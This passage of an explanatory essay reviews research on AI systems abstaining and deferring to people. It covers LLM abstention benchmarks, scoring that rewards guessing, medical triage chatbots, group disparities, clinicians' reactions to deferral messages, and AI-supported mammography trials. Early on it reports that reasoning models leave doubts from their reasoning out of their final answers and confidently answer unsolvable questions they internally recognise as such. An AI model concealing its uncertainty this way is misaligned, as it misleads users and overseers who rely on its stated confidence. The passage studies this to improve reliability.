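Scores for abstaining among the 20 models evaluated ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) abstained about equally well.

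Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. When the researchers let one of the models reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention stayed level or got worse. The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

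These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, but the results give no reason to expect that models will automatically get better at abstaining as they get better at answering. Instructions can help. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a prompt describing when a model should not answer, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, with little increase in needless abstention.

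Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace part of the problem to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 76 on average if it guesses, but only 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 30. Training models to do well on such tests will therefore teach them to guess. The researchers examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

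They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises a model's score on average only if its probability of being right is greater than *t*. This is equivalent to Chow's rule with a penalty of 1 − *t* for declining to answer. If *t* is 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. The model that guesses on all 30 uncertain questions gets 6 right and 24 wrong, so its score drops to 52, below the honest model's 70.

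Better scoring would remove an incentive for models to guess when unsure, but it would not by itself enable them to detect their errors. Kalai and colleagues also show that some errors follow from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. They expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once. Rare facts leave no pattern to learn, so errors concentrate in the cases that few people have written about.

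### Chatbots that judge medical urgency

A chatbot asked about symptoms defers to a person when it advises seeing a doctor, and keeps the case when it advises waiting at home. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for such questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes an independent test of the service, published in *Nature Medicine* the following month. Physicians wrote 60 scenarios, and three physicians agreed on how urgent each was. The researchers then presented each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations.

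ChatGPT Health's errors clustered at the two ends of the urgency scale. Lin's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases and understated that of 52% of emergencies, but did well on the two levels in between. A system that leans towards a middle answer when uncertain would produce this pattern. ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes correctly but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In one asthma scenario, its explanation mentioned early signs of respiratory failure, yet it advised the patient to wait.

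The service's suicide alerts, which direct users to a crisis line, were also unreliable. They appeared more consistently when users described vague thoughts of self-harm than when users named a method, although naming a method usually signals greater danger. The alerts are meant to put users in touch with a person, so a missing alert is a failure of deferral.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the 52% figure represents 33 of 64 answers and comes from just four scenarios, two about asthma and two about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The instructions also required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. Asking for more information is one of the most sensible responses to an unclear case, and the test cannot show whether the chatbot would have done so if allowed.

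Six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not ChatGPT Health, were given the original prompts. On the same four scenarios, without the 16 variations, the models rated the emergency too low in 8 of 48 answers, all on one asthma case. When patients' messages sounded more natural and the models replied freely, the share rated too low rose to 50%. But all of those answers recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as less than an emergency. And 60% of the free replies on these scenarios told the patient to check or report something and to seek more urgent help depending on the result. The original test is good evidence that ChatGPT Health can miss particular emergencies, but only weak support for the claim that it misses half of them.

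Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found fewer missed emergencies in a larger comparison, *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave 15 chatbots 112 psychiatric cases, each in a single message with all the relevant facts. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, but in all 23 they still recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often noticed that the patient was getting much worse but gave weight to the absence of a familiar warning sign, such as suicidal intent.

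Weilnhammer and colleagues also asked the chatbots how confident they were. They answered "high" 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 missed emergencies. A hospital that had a clinician review only the less confident answers would have caught none of those emergencies.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong ratings, 763 were too urgent. Overstating urgency is usually the safer mistake for any single patient, but it moves work to clinics and emergency departments, and people with real emergencies may wait longer if those departments fill up.

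Hard cases are also difficult to recognize because users do not know which facts matter. Lin describes a British experiment in which 1,298 adults worked through medical scenarios with either a chatbot or a source of their choice. The chatbots identified 95% of the conditions when given the complete scenarios, but only 34% when participants described the scenarios in conversation, which was no better than the result for people using a search engine. The participants often left out information that the chatbot needed. A system that noticed the missing information could ask for it, which would make the case easier without passing it to a person.

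Such results go out of date quickly. In June 2026, OpenAI said that its free default model had caught up with its most advanced models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). Those tests measure the quality of answers, so a model can improve on them and still give its remaining mistakes a high confidence score.

### Whose cases the machine gets wrong

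A system's confident mistakes may fall mostly on one group of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that letting a system abstain can raise its average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups.

This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose a model learns to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. The shortcut works for patients who already have the tube. A patient whose lung has just collapsed does not have one yet, so the model confidently reports a healthy lung. The threshold then removes mistakes about other patients where the model was unsure, but leaves these confident mistakes.

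Here is a hypothetical example with 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, for whom the shortcut fails:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the machine decides every case | 90 of 900 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Cases the machine declines | 180 | 20 |
| Errors among those declined cases | 72 | 5 |
| Errors on the cases it keeps | 18 of 720 (2.5%) | 25 of 80 (31%) |

Across both groups, the machine's error rate falls from 12% to 5.4%, but for group B it rises slightly, from 30% to 31%. Declining group B's cases by confidence score works worse than declining them at random, since 20 random cases would have included six errors on average instead of five.

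If reviewers get all the declined cases right, total errors fall from 10% to 2% in group A and from 30% to 25% in group B. If reviewers get a quarter of those cases wrong, total errors still fall to 7% in group A but remain at 30% in group B.

A group can also lose out when the system declines its cases too often. Its members then wait longer for a decision, or get none if nobody takes over. This can happen to people who write in a language the system has rarely processed, which is a known problem in content moderation.

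Operators could set a separate threshold for each group, as Singh and colleagues did for each class. That works if the scores rank each group's cases reasonably well and are just too high or too low overall for some groups. It would help little in the example, because the score ranks many of group B's errors above its correct answers. Operators could instead send all of group B's cases to people, which lowers that group's total risk if people get fewer than 30% of them wrong.

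Jones and colleagues addressed the cause by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. They found that declining uncertain cases then improved accuracy for each group. Developers can do this only if they know which groups to look for, so in the X-ray example somebody would first have to notice the tube.

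## How do people decide when the machine declines?

Simulations that use people's stored answers assume that people decide a case the same way whether or not a machine has declined it. In practice, people usually know when it has. A doctor who reads "the model defers to you" may examine the patient more carefully, or may take the missing prediction as a hint about what is wrong. Researchers can only find out which happens by testing people.

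### Clinicians who see "the model defers to you"

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. The clinicians worked through written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have any combination of these, or none. Each condition has a standard treatment, so the researchers could score clinicians on both diagnosing and treating it. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the right diagnoses.

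An AI model scored every patient from 0 to 100 for each condition, making 135 predictions in all. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose 28 predictions to withhold, only about 11% of which were correct. No real system could choose so well, but this method let the researchers study how people respond to deferral separately from the quality of the confidence score.

Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw every prediction. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28 bad predictions, while the rest stayed visible. A clinician might therefore see a high score for heart failure, a low one for COPD and the message for pneumonia. These are the results for the conditions on which the model was mostly wrong:

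| | Clinician alone | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needless treatments, among patients who did not need them | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients who needed them | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without the condition | 28% | 44% | 21% |
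| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Bad predictions lowered accuracy, as expected from automation bias. Withholding them partly restored treatment accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. Needless treatments returned to their old level, but missed treatments were about as common when clinicians saw the message as when they saw the bad predictions. The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant.

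Diagnosis fared better than treatment. Accuracy recovered almost completely, and this result deserves at least as much weight as the treatment result because the researchers chose the study's size to detect changes in diagnostic accuracy. But the errors shifted in the same direction as for treatment, with fewer false diagnoses and more missed ones, though neither rate differed significantly from the unaided level. The message seems to have made clinicians more reluctant to diagnose the condition, a change that a hospital would miss if it tracked only overall diagnostic accuracy.

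### The effect on all the decisions together

*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence scores in medical AI, cites this experiment as evidence that deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". The full results don't support that strong a claim. On the 107 predictions that always stayed visible, treatment accuracy was 76% for clinicians alone and 83% for those in the deferral group. When the two sets are weighted by size, overall accuracy was about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with the bad ones withheld. Clinicians did worse on the withheld conditions, but their gains on the others more than made up for it.

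The overall benefit is less clear for missed treatments. They fell from 15% to 11% on conditions with visible predictions, a drop that could be due to chance, and rose by 11 percentage points on conditions where predictions were withheld. If predictions were withheld for more than about 27% of the conditions that needed treatment, clinicians using the system would have missed more treatments overall than clinicians working alone. A hospital should also expect a smaller gain than these results suggest, because a real confidence score would be worse at identifying which predictions to hide.

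### Why clinicians treated less

The clinicians in the deferral group had apparently understood the message. Before continuing, they had to answer a question about its meaning. The right answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted the condition, and that they should make the assessment on their own. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians still took the message as a sign that the condition was absent. Another possible cause they suggest is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure has an explanation for the breathlessness and may think less about pneumonia.

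The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no group had the bad predictions removed without seeing a message. It also had no group that treated all nine patients unaided. Everyone treated the three unaided patients first, so some of the change could come from tiredness or practice.

The researchers also compared subgroups, but these were too small to test the differences for statistical significance. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time than physicians, reacted more strongly to bad predictions. Their treatment accuracy fell from 66% to 48% when they saw the bad predictions and was 61% when the tool withheld them. Physicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 52% when they saw the predictions and was 54% when the tool withheld them. Missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 percentage points in both groups when the tool deferred, so longer training gave no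 protection against that error.

Experience with such tools may help. The 78 clinicians who had already used a decision support tool at work were as accurate when the machine deferred to them as when they worked unaided, and their missed treatments rose by only 2 points, compared with 13 points among the 181 who had not used one. The experienced clinicians may have learned to read these messages correctly with practice, but they were also older and more often physicians, and any of these differences might explain the result.

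Participants completed the task online in about 20 minutes, for a $50 gift card. Clinicians on a ward can examine the patient, ask a colleague, or change the treatment the next morning if the patient is no better. They also have more interruptions, and more to lose from a mistake. The study is good evidence that a deferral message can change decisions, but the size of the effect in a working hospital is unknown.

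### Volunteers who look for animals

Bondi and colleagues found that a deferral message helped. Each of their online participants said whether an animal was present in 80 of the deferred Serengeti photographs. They saw 20 with no information from the AI, 20 with a notice that it had deferred, 20 with its prediction, and 20 with both. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model was wrong on exactly half.

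Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no information and 61.9% with the notice alone. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. The drop came from photographs for which the model's prediction was wrong. On these, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

Bondi and colleagues think people took the notice as a sign that a photograph was difficult and so concentrated more. They did not measure how long people looked, so this remains a guess. But participants still did no better than chance on the photographs that the model got wrong, even when they saw no misleading prediction. The original Serengeti volunteers' 96% accuracy on all images would have been a poor guide to how accurate these participants would be on the deferred ones.

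### How both results can hold

In the wildlife task, the AI declined the only question on the screen, so nothing else there suggested an answer. In the hospital task, it declined one of three questions and answered the other two, so a clinician could draw a conclusion from which questions it answered and which it declined.

Clinicians too took the message as a sign of difficulty. On a four-point scale, they rated the cases with withheld predictions at 1.27 on average, compared with 1.17 for such cases without AI. But concentrating harder may also help more with a photograph than with a patient's test results. Someone who searches the horizon for another ten seconds may find a distant antelope, while a patient's blood tests and X-ray can conflict, and rereading them does not always resolve the conflict.

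The two studies also used different comparisons. Bondi and colleagues compared the effects of different messages on people who already knew that an AI was helping to sort the photographs, whereas the clinicians made their unaided decisions before they had heard of the tool. The main wildlife result is for overall accuracy. In the hospital study, overall diagnostic accuracy also barely changed under deferral, and the researchers found the problem only after they separated missed conditions from false alarms.

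Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would carry over to other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They gave the same task to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs, and the deferral notice helped both, but the effects of the predictions differed. Both studies largely contradict the assumption that people ignore a machine's deferral, but their results differ on whether knowing about it helps.

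### What to send along with the case

When a system hands a case to a person, it could also pass on its own uncertain prediction, but most of the evidence suggests this is a bad idea. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with different amounts of information. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and at other times they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers scored the assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

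The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's probabilities did not on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The probabilities helped when the AI was confident and hurt when it was uncertain. A system that defers by confidence gives people the uncertain cases. The probabilities didn't help more partly because radiologists treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. If a faint shadow on an X-ray raises both the radiologist's and the AI's estimate of disease, the radiologist counts the same evidence twice.

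Radiologists benefit from knowing a patient's clinical history, but a deferred case may reach a radiologist in another city as an image alone. That radiologist lacks the information that gives people an advantage over the machine, so past decisions made with full records would overstate how well they will do.

Seeing the AI's uncertain predictions barely helped the online participants who judged whether statements were true in an experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the statements on which it was confident and people decided the rest after seeing its estimate of the probability that each was true. Hiding that estimate made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimate that with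 GPT-5.6 Sol, the best division of the work would leave people far fewer statements and would barely beat letting the AI decide everything.

Showing a prediction can also make people answer when they should hold back. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 876 people in which participants who automatically saw AI advice were much less willing to suspend judgement. Their accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower than without advice, or 13 points lower when a correct answer carried stakes. Someone given a hard case sometimes ought to order another test or call a specialist, and seeing a machine's guess may discourage that.

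The exception is a prediction that comes with reasons. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) had a language model hand uncertain cases to people, along with guidance for deciding them. In their pilot study, every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it, and it helped people reach the right answer even when the model's own answer was wrong. Perhaps stated reasons help more than a bare label because people can check them against the case. But this was only a pilot, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer could mislead people, so I would not base a hospital system on it yet.

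### The other cases in the pile

The cases people have already seen also affect how they judge a deferred case. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, show that deferral can fill a reviewer's queue with one kind of case. They tested three deferral methods on recognising collapsed lungs, using training images of which about 3% belonged to the rarer class. Each method deferred about 10% of all images, but 38% to 48% of those in the rarer class.

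The researchers then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the galaxies were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when those were in the majority.

This is the reverse of a problem in airport security, where screeners overlook weapons because they so rarely see one. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that their participants behaved like students in a multiple-choice exam who have answered "B" five times in a row and start to doubt the sixth. In the lopsided queues, a switch to the other answer was more likely to be wrong the longer a participant had been giving the same one. The participants were not experts and never learned whether they were right, so radiologists who get feedback may adapt. But the researchers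 suggest telling reviewers that one kind of case may dominate the queue, which takes almost no effort to try.

Declining some cases can also affect whether people follow the advice a system does give. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. Everyone received sound advice on the last two, but for one group the AI showed "No advice available." on two randomly chosen earlier decisions. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, those who had seen the AI abstain switched to its recommendation on the last two decisions 53.3% of the time, against 38.2% for those who had always received advice. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% for those who had seen it abstain and 73.4% for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

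The self-rated experts may have found an adviser less tiresome when it sometimes gave no advice. But the comparison group got advice to choose a different but equally good option on two of the earlier decisions, which could have annoyed people who had already chosen well. The experiment also measured whether people took later advice, so it provides little evidence of how they handled the decisions on which they got none.

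### Deciding in a hurry

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases experts abandoned an initially correct evaluation because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make experts rely more heavily on the wrong advice when they followed it.

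*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which also studied pathology, found that people relied more on AI under time pressure too. Hiding a bad prediction should therefore be especially useful when people are in a hurry. But the study also found that hurrying lowered performance markedly when people worked without AI, as they do on declined cases, and less when they had its help. Neither study tested deferral itself, so the combined effect is unknown.

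### What the message should say

For a single yes-or-no question, the wildlife study supports telling people that the system has declined without showing them its prediction. When a system answers several questions about the same case, the notice should also rule out the interpretation that seems to have misled clinicians. It might read: "No prediction for pneumonia. This does not mean that pneumonia is unlikely. Please assess it separately." Better wording may not be enough, since the clinicians had already passed a test on what the message meant. Designers could also have clinicians record their own view of the condition that has no prediction before they see the scores for the others. Another option is to withhold all the scores for that patient, but this would lose some of the benefit of the good predictions.

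The system should give the reviewer the case's history and, where possible, the reason for the handover. A reviewer who reads "this image is too blurred to read" knows to get another image, which they couldn't learn from "the model defers to you". No experiment described here compared messages with and without a reason.

Training should do more than explain what deferral means. Qazi and colleagues (2026), cited in *OmniMed-Jev*, found that flawed AI output lowered clinicians' accuracy even after training in AI literacy. Practice on deferred cases, with the right answers given afterwards, seems more promising, particularly if it includes patients who turn out to have the condition that the model declined to assess. Clinicians with experience of such tools had better results, which is weak evidence for this.

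All these experiments were too short to detect a gradual loss of skill. A hospital that introduces deferral could test its own message by showing different versions at random and counting missed treatments separately from needless ones.

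## Does it work in medical imaging?

Breast-cancer screening provides the best evidence so far that leaving easy cases to a machine can work. Researchers have tested versions of this approach on hundreds of thousands of women, with radiologists reading new images as they came in. One trial later counted the cancers that screening had missed.

In three large European studies, software scored mammograms for signs of cancer, and radiologists gave less attention to those with low scores. In Sweden, one radiologist read them instead of two. In Germany, radiologists read them with a tag marking them as probably normal. In Spain, researchers tested what would happen if nobody read them.

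### Double reading, recalls and interval cancers

Most organised screening programmes in Europe use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If one of them sees something suspicious, radiologists often discuss the images at a consensus meeting. They then either clear the woman or recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

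Having a second radiologist read each scan makes screening slightly safer but takes about twice as much of the radiologists' time. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading.

Researchers judge screening partly by its interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear result and the next scheduled screening. Some of these tumours grew after the mammogram, but others were already visible on it. In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous images. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång calls the interval cancer rate a very good surrogate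 for deaths from breast cancer.

Interval cancers are especially useful for judging a division of work between software and people because a missed tumour counts whether the software gave it a low score, a radiologist overlooked it, or both. The number of cancers found at screening is a weaker measure because it leaves out missed tumours and rises when screening finds tumours that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis).

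### One radiologist for low scores, two for high ones

The Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), is the only one of the three that assigned women at random. Once a woman's images were ready, a computer allocated them to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists saw these marks only after first examining the images without them.

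Lång and colleagues reported on the first 80,000 women. This is how the examinations in the AI group divided:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | One, with marks | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two, with marks | 208 | 14 |

Examinations with a score of 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Two people still read each of these examinations, now with the program's marks. Only the other examinations, where cancers were much rarer, went from two readers to one. The hard cases therefore got more expert attention than the easy ones, and at least as much as before. No one had to give them to a less qualified person or spend less time on them.

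This was triage, with a coverage of zero: the program never cleared a woman by itself.

The trial's designers also deliberately used automation bias. Radiologists could see each examination's score, and Lång and colleagues expected them to recall fewer healthy women when the score was low and overlook fewer cancers when it was high. The share of healthy women recalled was 1.5% in both groups, so the scores did not seem to cause needless alarm. But the researchers warn that radiologists may come to rely on them too heavily.

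These early results could not show whether readers working alone were missing more cancers. In earlier studies of the same version of Transpara, only 45% of interval cancers came from examinations with a score of 10, so more than half of the cancers that would appear later could be expected among examinations that now had a single reader.

The final results addressed this worry. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) analysed 105,915 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, against 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), although the researchers did not test that difference for significance. In the part of the trial that Lång and colleagues analysed, radiologists did 44% fewer readings for the AI group.

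The news site ecancer described this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, which is more than the trial established. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. An increase of 18% would mean about 0.3 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

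Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening found, was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both. Combined with the interval-cancer rates, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have helped those women, but some may have been harmless. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never cause any trouble. Among the first 80,000 women, screening found 60 of them in the AI group and 38 in the other.

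Even with these doubts, MASAI is strong evidence because it measured what happened to women under the whole arrangement, including those whose cancers both the program and the radiologists missed. The main question is how widely the result applies. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were also unusually experienced. Of the 16 taking part, 14 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging, and the trial let no one with less than two years' experience read alone. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might get worse results from dropping the second reader.

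### A normal tag and a safety net

In PRAIM, the German live test of Vara's software by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists also read the examinations that the software had tagged as normal. They could see the tags in their lists before they began to read. A second feature, the safety net, operated after the radiologist had read the examination without help. If the radiologist judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

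In the AI group of 260,739 women, radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count the 204 as cancers that radiologists would otherwise have missed, though the second reader might have caught some of them. The alert came after the radiologist's own judgement, so it could not influence the first look, and automation bias is less of a danger.

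Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a difference of 17.6%. They recalled about the same share of women. But these figures are heavily adjusted, because the AI group contained too many easy cases. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and some read all the images tagged normal in it, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program had practical advantages, such as zooming in on all four images at once and making consensus meetings with colleagues easier.

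Eisemann and colleagues discovered this while the study was running and changed their analysis. They gave the most weight to examinations that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the software, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the images as normal. Before this correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. When the researchers ran the same analysis on a made-up intervention that should have had no effect, they found a difference of only 0.8%, which suggests that the correction works. The correction still cannot remove the influence of factors they did not think of, as random assignment would have done.

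Radiologists read examinations tagged as normal faster than the others, but the researchers could not time the control group. Nobody knows, therefore, whether radiologists using the software spent more time on difficult images than before or just read the easy ones faster.

The tag may also have made radiologists less alert. The software scored the control group's images too, but radiologists could not see the results. Among examinations that the software classified as normal, the control group's radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 women, or 23 per 100,000. In the AI group, where at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 20 in 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. These numbers are small, and the radiologists' choices about when to use the software could have affected them. But the gap is what one would expect if people look less carefully at images tagged as normal. At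 the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 16 more cancers among the AI group's tagged examinations, many fewer than the 204 found after a safety-net alert.

Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower. Automating these readings is tempting because it could avoid many recalls that find no cancer. In the AI group, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose images the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them had cancer. That is about one in 95, compared with about one in six among the other recalls.

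Like Leibig and colleagues' simulation, the calculation assumes that the reading of the other images doesn't change, and it leaves out cancers that nobody found. When the study was published, the researchers had not yet counted interval cancers, so they could not say how many women whose images were tagged normal were diagnosed with cancer between screenings.

### Leaving the low-risk mammograms unread

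The Spanish trial, AITIC, tested this last step on 31,301 women in Córdoba. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) assessed every woman's images in two ways. The first was ordinary double reading. In the second, the same version of Transpara as in MASAI classed examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal without any human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with its help.

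The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3, but it recalled 14.8% more women. The trial tested for noninferiority, which means it set in advance how much worse the AI strategy could do and still count as no worse in practice. The limit for recalls was a 5% increase, so the AI strategy failed on that measure.

The strategy raised the recall rate from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about 220 more women, and found 30 more cancers, 228 instead of 198. That is about one more cancer for every seven additional recalls, roughly the usual ratio in this programme, so the extra recalls were no more wasteful than the existing ones. Almost all of the change came from standard mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, both detection and recalls stayed about the same.

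The additional cancers must all have been found in images that radiologists read with the program's help, since no one read the others. According to OncoDaily's article on the trial, the AI strategy found 54 cancers that double reading missed, but it missed 24 that double reading found. Eleven of those were in examinations that the program had cleared, and radiologists using the program missed the other 13. A hospital that gave its radiologists the program's help and also had them read the low-risk images might therefore have found most of the 11 as well. Leaving the low-risk images unread saved labour but missed some cancers, and the program's help with the other images more than made up for that loss.

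ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from the company that makes Transpara, cites a comparison of 11 cancers missed with the program and 54 missed without it. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, because the 24 includes cancers that radiologists dismissed, and those women are no better off than women whose cancers the program cleared. The page also reports that for 10 of the 11 cancers, only one of the two radiologists in ordinary double reading had spotted the cancer, so these were probably hard to see.

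A paired design, which uses both strategies on the same women, makes the comparison precise because differences between groups of women cannot distort it. It is also safer, since doctors can follow up a suspicion raised by either strategy. But because of this follow-up, the study can't show everything that would happen under one strategy alone. If only double reading finds a woman's tumour, for example, doctors treat it, and nobody learns whether it would have become an interval cancer had the hospital used only the AI strategy.

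The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Double reading found 79% of these and the AI strategy 90%, but these figures leave out any cancers that both missed. If both had missed another 80, the true figures would be 60% and 69%. Later follow-up could find those 80, but they would count as misses for both strategies, so the AI strategy would still have found 30 more cancers than double reading. Unlike MASAI, the trial could never show how many interval cancers each strategy leaves behind.

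Recalls rose in AITIC, but a recent review found the opposite. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) combined 13 studies covering about a million examinations and found that sorting by risk left detection unchanged and lowered recalls by 11%. By their count, only two of the 13 were live trials or evaluations, and the others were simulations. In a simulation with archived decisions, an unread examination drops out of the recall count, and the marks on the other images cannot prompt a radiologist to recall anyone. The marks could prompt recalls in Córdoba, which probably explains much of the difference.

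European rules have begun to allow mammograms that no radiologist reads. Vara received a European certificate in September 2026 that lets its software report normal screening examinations in 32 countries without a radiologist's review, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). ScreenPoint Medical, however, states that its current European certificate and US clearance do not cover using Transpara this way. A European certificate allows a company to sell a product for a given use, but whether a screening programme may use it that way can depend on national rules. German guidelines, for example, required two readers when Eisemann and colleagues did their study.

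### Chest X-rays that no doctor reads

Hospitals take far more chest X-rays than mammograms, and many of the chest X-rays show nothing wrong. About 330,000 X-rays in the UK were waiting more than 30 days for a report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). If software could clear the normal ones, patients with a suspicious shadow might get an answer sooner.

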